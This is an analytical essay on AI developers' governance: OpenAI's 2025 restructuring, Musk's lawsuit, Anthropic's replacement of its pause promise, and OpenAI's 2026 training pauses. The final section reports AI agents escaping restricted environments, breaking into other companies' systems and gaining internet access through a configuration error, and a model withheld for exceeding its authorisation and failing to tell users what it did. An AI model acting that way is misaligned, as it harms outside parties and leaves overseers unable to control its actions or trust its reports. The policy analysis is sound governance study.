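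Bonta supervises charities that hold assets in California. He recorded his terms with OpenAI in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), where he notes that he relied solely on what OpenAI had told him. He and Jennings decided not to object to the new structure, but neither the memorandum nor Jennings's announcement includes a finding that OpenAI needed it to keep up with rivals, or that the world would be safer if OpenAI kept up.

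### The attorneys general's terms

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. In Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), four of the critics count 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained first. These are the most important for safety:

- On safety and security issues, the public benefit corporation's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
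- A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can require safety measures or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the corporation but can attend all its board meetings.
- The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them.
- The corporation must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
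- The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change to the corporation's mission.

These terms go well beyond what Delaware requires of an ordinary public benefit corporation. The critics welcomed them as a substantial improvement on the December plan, but still thought the restructuring went against OpenAI's charitable mission.

### What stayed and what went

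Compared with the structure of 2019, the nonprofit gained shares and lost authority:

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | In all decisions | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of management | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Investors' profits | Capped | Not capped |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, according to press reports, plus all profits above the caps | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
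| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No separate right |
| Independent majority on the board | Yes | Yes |
| Promise to stop and assist | Charter had priority over profit by contract | Charter still applies, but is not in the corporation's founding document |

The nonprofit holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares.

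Whether the nonprofit did well financially depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its old profit caps, so this example uses invented ones, and it ignores the warrant. Suppose that investors and employees would have received 98% of the first $10 trillion of profits, and the nonprofit would have received the other 2% and everything above $10 trillion. If OpenAI eventually made $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $100 billion under the old terms, but would receive $1.3 trillion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI made $50 trillion, it would have received $40.2 trillion under the old terms, but would receive $13 trillion under the new ones. The new terms are better for the nonprofit as long as total profits stay below about $13 trillion. In this example, the nonprofit gave up much of its claim on profits above $10 trillion in return for a larger share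 of the profits below that.

The change also affects incentives to race. The caps worked somewhat like a windfall clause, which makes developers safer in Bova and colleagues' model by reducing what they gain from winning. Without caps, OpenAI's investors have more to gain from enormous success. The warrant gives the nonprofit a similar incentive, since it pays only if the company grows very quickly. Not for Private Gain warns that this incentive could bias the safety committee when it decides whether to release a model.

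Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, which made it easier for OpenAI to buy computing power elsewhere. But OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft. With bills of that size, OpenAI would find a long pause hard to afford, even if its legal structure allowed one.

The nonprofit's control also depends on who exercises it. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the corporation's board. The terms gave OpenAI a year to have at least two directors who served only the nonprofit. Other shareholders can remove the corporation's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes match shareholdings, holders of about nine-tenths of the shares outside the nonprofit would have to agree, so this threat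 to its control is fairly weak for now.

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That goes a little too far, since the nonprofit's board did remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023. But nearly all of OpenAI's employees supported him, and he was back within days. The old board had full legal control and still could not enforce its decision, so even under the 2019 structure the nonprofit had less power in practice than it had legally.

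### Musk's lawsuit left the main question open

In 2024, Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of betraying the charity and enriching themselves. He asked the court to undo the restructuring, remove both men from their positions and make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit. As the founder of xAI, he had a commercial interest in the outcome. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations had come with no promise that it would remain a nonprofit, and that he had himself once pushed for a for-profit company to compete with Google.

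On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury in Oakland, California, found after about 90 minutes that Musk had sued too late. The time limits were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The jury found that he had known of the relevant conduct as early as 2021. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict.

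OpenAI won completely on those claims, but the verdict is very little evidence of whether the restructuring was right. The jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken its charitable obligations, because the verdict form required jurors to skip that question if they found that the claim was late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the case.

Musk said he would appeal. Because the case still included other claims, he first asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to make her decision on the charity claims final so that he could appeal at once. According to Mondaq's review, she had not done so by 10 August 2026, and he had not filed an appeal. The remaining claims concern competition law, including whether OpenAI and Microsoft used their partnership to shut out rivals such as xAI. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubts about these claims because of the "fierce competition" in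 AI. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she appointed another federal judge in July to mediate them.

### Whether competition required this much money

OpenAI is right that frontier AI is expensive. Amodei, who has no reason to help OpenAI's case, expected a single frontier model to cost billions within a few years. Evidence at Musk's trial showed that OpenAI had also considered many other ways of raising money, including a cryptocurrency.

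Some of the figures in OpenAI's letter are less convincing. The totals for Google and Meta covered each company's capital spending, including data centres for products such as search and social media, so they overstate what OpenAI needed to match. OpenAI also wrote that developing GPT-3 cost billions of dollars. Development costs more than training alone, but this is hard to reconcile with Amodei's estimate that training Claude 3, almost four years later, cost at most $300 million.

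More importantly, the letter treats rivals' spending as if OpenAI had no part in causing it, though much of that spending followed the boom that ChatGPT started. If OpenAI raises more money, its rivals will have reason to do the same, and OpenAI may end up no further ahead while all of them develop AI faster.

The Charter also requires OpenAI to be at the cutting edge, not to be first. Companies that lost first place in recent years often regained it within months. OpenAI needed enough money to stay in contention, which is probably still a very large sum, but it never said how much less this would cost than leading.

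### Whether the money required this structure

OpenAI's best evidence is that investors attached conditions to their money. People about to invest billions have a strong reason to say what they want, and these investors wanted ordinary shares. But OpenAI's letter doesn't identify any investor who declined or any amount the company lost. Investors also have a reason to ask for better terms even when they would accept the existing ones. OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to about $300 billion by April 2025 under the old structure, although investors expected that structure to change.

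OpenAI also helped create the pressure it described. It accepted money on the condition that it restructure, then cited that condition as a reason to restructure. It could reply that nobody offered enough money without such conditions, but only OpenAI and its investors know whether that is true.

OpenAI could make some of the changes it wanted without making the others. Investors may have disliked the profit caps, the lack of ordinary shares and the nonprofit's control for different reasons. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end all three. It then kept nonprofit control in a weaker form and accepted 20 further conditions, but investors did not leave. By the time of Musk's trial, its valuation was $852 billion. So investors will accept a public purpose and some outside control if they can own ordinary shares.

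Removing the caps on investors' profits is harder to justify. OpenAI said in May 2025 that the caps had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not when there are many strong competitors. If that is right, profits high enough to reach the caps are now unlikely, and keeping the caps would have cost investors little. If investors do expect such profits, the public gave up something very valuable. OpenAI could fairly say that investors avoid complicated terms even when those terms are unlikely to matter. Yet investors accepted the warrant, which, like the caps, gives the nonprofit more if OpenAI does extremely well, so they might have accepted a larger one.

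OpenAI therefore didn't need everything it asked for to stay competitive. The evidence supports a change to ordinary shares much better than it supports removing every limit on profits or the December plan to end nonprofit control.

### Whether the new structure still serves the mission

Even if OpenAI needed the money, its case also depends on its lead being less risky than a rival's. In the earlier example, new investors raised a developer's chance of leading from 40% to 50%. Before the change, the risk was 10% if the developer led and 30% if a rival did (R). Restructuring then lowers total risk only if the developer's own risk stays below 14%.

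The result is different if the developer would otherwise have little chance of leading. Suppose that chance was only 5% under the old structure, making total risk 29%. If restructuring raised it to 50%, total risk would fall to 25% even if the developer's own risk doubled to 20%. This is the most favourable version of OpenAI's case, because even a very safe company protects few people if others don't follow it. But it requires OpenAI to have been close to dropping out of the race, and a company worth $300 billion probably wasn't.

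The critics doubted that OpenAI had any safety advantage to protect. They cited press reports that the company had shortened its safety testing. They also accused it of breaking a promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team, and of lobbying privately against regulation it supported in public. This is evidence that OpenAI fell short of its own standards, but it doesn't show that its rivals did better.

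More importantly, they argue that OpenAI's legal duty to humanity was the main thing that distinguished it from its competitors. Giving up that duty in order to win would remove much of the reason for wanting OpenAI to win. In terms of the test, a better chance of leading has no value once c is as high as R.

The attorneys general prevented the worst version of the restructuring, the December plan, under which directors would have had to weigh safety against profit and the nonprofit could not have stopped a release. Both problems now have a legal remedy, but it depends on a committee of part-time directors having the staff and independence to use it. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 board document that sets out the committee's exact powers.

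The terms are much weaker on speed. A decision to release a dangerous model is a safety issue, but a decision to buy more chips, start training the next model sooner or lobby against a law that would slow everyone down may not be. If these decisions count as ordinary business, directors must consider shareholders' interests when making them. The stop-and-assist promise is also easier to abandon than before. OpenAI must still publish the Charter, but the critics point out that the promise would legally bind the corporation only if it were in the certificate of incorporation.

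On safety issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. This rule does not settle when OpenAI should slow down, because directors could still release a risky model if they believed that a delay would let a less careful company take the lead.

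## Anthropic's replacement of its commitment to pause

OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing if a careful rival came close to AGI first. Anthropic's best-known promise was to pause if its own models became too dangerous for the safeguards it had ready. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise with commitments that depend on what its competitors do, arguing that the world could become less safe if one company paused while others went ahead.

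### What Anthropic promised from 2023

The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which Anthropic built on if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, then Anthropic had to protect it better against misuse and theft. Anthropic called each set of protections an AI Safety Level. It described the second and third levels in detail but left the later ones largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about what models at those levels could do.

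*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic would have to pause both development and deployment if the protections weren't ready in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) uses the same words.

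The promise had an exception from the start. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely, but only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, Anthropic added a broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would then add little to the danger. If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

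The policy's first serious test came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the third level for some of its models. To do so, it developed classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. The company later said it had managed this alone and at reasonable cost. So the promise made Anthropic safer without making it pause, but nobody found out what it would do if it couldn't get the safeguards ready.

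### Why Anthropic gave it up

In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons why the old one had become hard to keep. The first is that the thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available.

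Second, governments had not stepped in. Anthropic had hoped that by the time models reached the higher levels, governments would see the danger and help coordinate safeguards, but they had moved slowly and put more weight on competitiveness and growth.

Third, one company might be unable to put the safeguards for the higher levels in place alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. RAND describes its highest security level, SL5, as "currently not possible" and expects companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. A company that had promised to wait for such security could wait for years.

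This example is weaker than it looks. In the new policy, Anthropic recommends security of roughly SL4, even for AI that can automate research. SL4 is still very demanding, but it is one level below the one RAND called impossible. Anthropic was also free to decide what its undefined levels would require. It says it could have made them easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. That is to its credit, but it could presumably have chosen a standard between easy and impossible.

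Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds the competitive argument that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while more careful companies would no longer be able to do useful safety research.

The first of these claims is slightly overstated, because the developer that takes over when a leader pauses may not be the most careless one. Suppose Anthropic's two closest rivals carry risks of 20% and 30%, and each is equally likely to lead if Anthropic pauses. The risk if a rival leads is then 25%, so a pause looks better than it would if the riskier rival were certain to lead. The claim is closer to the truth if developers are fast because their protections are weak, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

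Anthropic's point about research depends on how long the pause lasts. A company that stops training more powerful models can still study the ones it has. Those models would eventually fall behind the frontier if the pause continued, and with leads of a few months this could happen within a year or so.

Anthropic also writes that "this situation has not yet arisen", though it thinks the situation is likely enough to prepare for. The sentence remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic therefore gave up the promise because of a forecast, before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. A company can reasonably change a rule before it has to break it, when it has more time to think. But the timing also means there is no case in which the old promise did the harm Anthropic feared.

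### The three scenarios

The new policy has two lists of safeguards. One contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the other contains what it thinks the whole industry should do. It won't promise to follow the second list alone. Appendix A sets out when it will follow that list, or at least move towards it:

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
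| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
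| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The first two scenarios apply only when somebody has built such a model or is about to.

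Anthropic promises that when it is in the lead, it will use that lead for safety, as a careful developer would according to the stay-ahead argument. But the promise lasts only as long as the lead. If a rival is three months behind, Anthropic can stop waiting after about three months, or sooner if the rival speeds up, whether or not Anthropic has made its own model safe. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that cares only about its own success also keeps its safety as high as its lead allows. The promise doesn't require much sacrifice, but it is still useful because a real company under pressure from investors might not do even this much.

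The second scenario requires every relevant competitor to be careful, so one careless company releases Anthropic from the duty. Suppose there are three competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to show that its model is safe. The chance that all three can is 51%. With five competitors, it falls to 33%. Anthropic would also have to find strong evidence about each of them, and companies keep much of their safety and security work secret.

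The third scenario doesn't depend on how capable anyone's models are, so it can apply at any time. It is the most likely of the three to change what Anthropic does from month to month, for example if another company publishes a better classifier. But a safeguard that Anthropic could easily copy would do little to slow it down.

### Doubt no longer counts in favour of waiting

The larger change is in what Anthropic must do when it is uncertain about its rivals. The 2024 policy required it to have its safeguards ready unless a rival's behaviour gave it a reason to lower them, but under the 2026 policy it has no duty to delay unless the evidence about its rivals is clear or strong.

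Suppose that Anthropic has built a highly capable model, can't yet argue that it has contained the risk, and thinks there is a 70% chance that no competitor will soon catch up. Under the old policy, it would have had to stop, because a 30% chance that a careless rival is close is hardly enough to say that one is about to pass the threshold. With the same model and the same rivals, Anthropic can go on under the new policy, because a 70% chance that nobody is close is hardly clear evidence of a lead.

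Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. This is odd, because it had just found its old thresholds too ambiguous, and those were about its own models, which it can test whenever it likes. The new commitments also depend on other companies' unreleased models and on safeguards it can't inspect.

### A close race with careless rivals

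None of the three scenarios covers a close race in which at least one rival has weak safeguards, yet people who argue for staying ahead usually have that situation in mind.

Appendix A leaves the decision to Anthropic when neither scenario applies, which may be the normal situation. When leads last a few months at most, a company will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is about to catch up, so the first scenario will seldom apply. The second does not apply if even one competitor close to the front can't show that its models are safe.

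Version 3.0 did not mention a pause in such a case. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect five weeks later, the company added that the commitments don't prevent it from being more cautious, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. It described this as mostly a clarification, which seems right, since Anthropic was already free to pause and the new sentence doesn't oblige it to. Anthropic has since used this freedom at least once, when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks even though no incident had prompted it to, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

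Anthropic still has duties in the uncovered case. When it builds AI that can automate research, it plans to do all of the following, whatever its rivals do:

- run ambitious research projects on security against the most capable attackers;
- keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems;
- test its models systematically for signs of bad intentions;
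- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- publish reports on all this, with review by at least one independent expert.

This is a serious list, but most of the items are activities, while the recommendations for the industry are about results. Under those recommendations, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that even its own chief executive couldn't use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic could do everything on its own list, find that it still can't make that argument, and continue anyway.

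Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it concludes that AI like its own is creating a high risk across the industry, but continues its own work partly because its models add little to the danger from everyone else's, it must report how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what good it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint some of its directors.

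These rules would force Anthropic to put the stay-ahead argument in writing and defend its claim to be safer than its rivals. They are the most useful part of the new policy for anyone who wants to check that claim. But they apply only after Anthropic decides that the industry-wide risk is high, and neither the board nor the trust has to use any particular standard when it approves a report.

### Nobody could agree when the threshold had been met

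Anthropic has changed its definition of the research threshold twice since February. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In version 3.1, Anthropic replaced this with two alternatives. The first was that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second was that progress was twice as fast as it would have been without AI's help, and that the automation of research or engineering plausibly accounted for a substantial part of that doubling.

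Version 3.4 makes the second alternative harder to meet. Progress must now also be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. Suppose the best past rate was 14 points a year on some index, and progress without AI would now have slowed to 7. If AI raises it to 14, progress is twice what it would otherwise have been, and Anthropic might have counted this as enough under version 3.1. Under version 3.4, the rate would have to reach 28.

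Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady rate of progress is not. That is sensible, but AI would be responsible for half of the progress in the example, which already matters a great deal for whether people still understand and control the research.

On 9 November, in a document on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said that the model did not seem to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in a filing to the US financial regulator before its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Both statements can be true, because the policy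 lets Anthropic count progress that it expects.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had by then examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration at less than double. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unredacted version that it was 1.97 times. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been met in July. But by November METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. METR itself estimated that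 progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

So people with excellent access to Anthropic's data disagreed about whether the company had met its own threshold. The disagreement seems honest, and it is visible partly because of Anthropic's openness. But it suggests that Anthropic will find it very hard to judge whether a rival is about to meet the same threshold, which the first two scenarios require it to do.

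Anthropic may also notice a significant acceleration too late. In October, it warned investors that it might not identify one until after it had happened, and a week later it added that this had happened before. A commitment to delay is much less useful if the company learns only after the dangerous work is done that the commitment applied. Anthropic partly solves this problem by counting expected progress, but that means relying on forecasts that outsiders can't see.

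In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating what the decision implied. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement from five days earlier in which co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against its policy. The old policy also had a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. If Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and decided that it had met that threshold, it would have needed to have the matching safeguards ready, stop, or show that a careless rival had made those safeguards pointless. Under the new policy, it has to do none of these unless it also finds that it is clearly ahead or that all its rivals are safe. This difference became relevant less than nine months after Anthropic changed the rule.

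### Anthropic judges its own lead

Anthropic decides whether it has a significant lead and when that lead has ended. It has a commercial interest in what it decides, because finding that it is far ahead could oblige it to stop. Anthropic usually tells customers and investors how good its models are, but here it would benefit from concluding that its rivals are close behind.

Outside reviewers are a partial remedy. Anthropic must get at least one full external review when a report covers highly capable models and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. It may not choose reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and since version 3.2 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve its choice. The trust can also ask for a review at other times. These are improvements, and METR's work shows that such a reviewer can disagree with Anthropic in public.

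A reviewer who sees only Anthropic's data can't tell how far behind OpenAI or Google is. Competition also limits what a reviewer can tell the public. Anthropic removed a good deal from METR's published findings, and McCandlish defended this partly on the grounds that the details could show other companies how to speed up. He may well be right, but outsiders still have to take some of the evidence on trust because of the same rivals that Anthropic cites as its reason for not promising to pause.

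### Whether the old promise was ever binding

Many people believed that Anthropic had bound itself to pause under certain conditions. In October 2023, Hubinger argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that responsible scaling policies were a better way to get a pause than an immediate halt, since a developer would have to stop if it couldn't meet conditions set in advance. Employees, recruits and outsiders could reasonably conclude that Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet those conditions, even if pausing was expensive.

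Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy at Anthropic, replied to this complaint in an essay when version 3.0 came out. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But he accepted that people could easily think the company had promised to pause even if other developers didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. He had argued for the change for about a year, and thought that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

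He is right about the text, since the exception for careless rivals dates from 2024. But few people read footnotes, and a company gains recruits and goodwill from the impression it gives, not only from its exact wording. His point about distortion is stronger. If a company has promised to stop when its models become too dangerous, its staff are under pressure to conclude that the models aren't quite that dangerous, or that the safeguards are good enough. Without that promise, a company may describe the risk more honestly, but it can also continue when the risk is high.

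Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who had seen an early draft, told TIME that the change was understandable but a bad sign for the world's ability to handle the risks. He thought Anthropic was moving into triage because methods for measuring and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that would raise the alarm. Although Anthropic could answer that its thresholds had not produced such a moment anyway, even an ambiguous threshold forces people to argue about whether they have crossed it.

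The new commitments are no harder to change than the old ones. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it could drop a commitment on the day the commitment would otherwise apply. The main protection against such changes is the embarrassment of making them, and that protection is weaker now that Anthropic has accepted the embarrassment once, in February.

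Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, includes the change in a list of reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The list also includes the comment "you can't do safety from second place", which Calvin attributes to Anthropic after the White House accord of September 2026. If that is Anthropic's view, the company has moved a long way from its 2023 argument, which only required it to be near the front.

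Amodei answered Calvin with a list of his own, including Anthropic's support for California's AI safety law, its very strict filters on biology and its delay of an earlier model, Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive for Anthropic, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left it little choice. The list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts a loss for safety. Outsiders now have to rely on this kind of evidence in the uncovered case, because they have no promise to hold the company to.

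### Whether a conditional promise can start anything

Critics also worry that Anthropic has given up its ability to make others follow. A company that stops unconditionally gives its rivals something to respond to, but if it will stop only once its rivals are safe, they may end up waiting for each other. If two developers adopted only the second scenario, each could wait for strong evidence about the other, and neither would ever have to act. In the game that Fudenberg and Koh describe, two firms can get stuck this way even though both would rather slow down.

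Anthropic's defenders can reply that the unconditional promise hadn't started a coordinated pause either, though other companies copied the policy's form. GovAI adds that such frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union, and these laws apply to companies that would never have made the promise voluntarily. But most of these laws require developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which is much less than a duty to pause.

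The right kind of conditional promise can even be better at starting coordination. Many people will join an agreement that takes effect only when everyone has signed, because none of them risks making the sacrifice alone. The windfall clause that Bova and colleagues propose works like this. For the same to work among AI developers, each would have to make a matching promise, and someone they all trust would have to check whether the conditions had been met. Anthropic's second scenario has the right general form, but the company's competitors haven't promised anything in return, and Anthropic itself does the checking.

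Anthropic could have kept more of the old promise's force by reversing the burden of proof. It could have promised to pause in a close race unless it had, and published, strong evidence that a particular rival was about to build a highly capable model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic would still not have had to pause while a reckless company took the lead. Rivals would also have had a reason to show that they were safe, since Anthropic would then have had to pause.

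### The rival clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's policy of this kind is its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

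The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a looser clause. The company argued that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every developer of dangerous models adopts them. It therefore treated these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

| Policy | Starting point | What changes it | What still applies |
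|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Safeguards or a pause | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledging the risk and pressing for regulation |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended safeguards | Other developers don't adopt similar ones | Nothing specified in the clause |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Required safeguards | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | A public announcement, and stronger safeguards than the rival's |
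| Anthropic, July 2026 | No duty to pause | Anthropic is clearly ahead, or all relevant rivals have strong safeguards | Anthropic's own plans, and an explanation if it relies on comparisons with rivals |

OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's current policy in one important way. OpenAI can weaken its safeguards only after a rival has released a dangerous system, an event outsiders can often observe, while Anthropic can go ahead in a close race without such an event. But Anthropic commits to delay when it has a clear lead and, when it doesn't, to explain in some detail how rivals affected its decision.

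However, OpenAI's minimum standard is weak because it depends on the least careful company. If a rival releases a dangerous model with hardly any safeguards, OpenAI can weaken its own safeguards until they are only somewhat better. The developer with the weakest protections would then set the standard for safety, much as Anthropic feared such a developer would set the pace.

The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but it works badly when several companies apply it separately. Suppose a reckless release has raised the risk of severe harm to 20%, and five other developers each consider weakening their safeguards. Each calculates that doing so would add only one percentage point, which it doesn't consider meaningful. If all five go ahead, the risk rises to about 25%.

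## OpenAI's training pauses and its unreleased model in 2026

OpenAI had reserved the right to weaken its safeguards if a rival was careless. But between July and October 2026, it paused parts of its work while its rivals were free to continue. It did so after AI agents it was training or testing escaped their restricted environments and some broke into other companies' systems. The pauses are an imperfect test of whether a frontier developer loses its lead by slowing down.

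### What OpenAI stopped, and when it started again

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results.

| When | What OpenAI held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| From July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | OpenAI reviewed them one by one and resumed some under tighter controls |
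| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of its Astra model | OpenAI restarted the run, but still held back some smaller experimental ones |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | OpenAI restarted training without internet access |
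| Late September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

OpenAI described the summer pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Neither post gives the date the two weeks began, and the company did not answer questions about it, according to Shepparton News.

OpenAI also had a reason for caution separate from the July incident, in which Astra played no part. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of its safety framework, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

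The September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI said it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October.

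OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but never did, because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Its replacement came out in November, so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer for an upgrade than OpenAI had planned.

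OpenAI wrote that the summer pause "did not halt all research". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, computing power moved to other work, and the number of experiments per researcher reached a high in August.

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of how far the pauses could have set OpenAI back. The two pauses of known length total 25 days, and the top score on Epoch's index, which rises 14 points a year, gains about one point in that time. In July, OpenAI led the index by only 0.3 points, so it could have lost first place if it had made no progress for 25 days while its rivals continued as usual. The actual setback from the pauses was probably smaller because so much work continued during them, although the hold on the largest run lasted longer than two weeks.

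### OpenAI's position before and after

OpenAI still led Epoch's index after the summer pauses. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run, and Epoch gave the model a record 167 points. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI built the model with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips.

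OpenAI did worse on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which uses a different mix of tests. On 7 September, Astra shared first place with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at 53 points. By 29 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. OpenAI lost its share of first place during the second pause, but the pause can hardly have caused this. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause, and no model that OpenAI stopped training that week would have been ready to compete with it.

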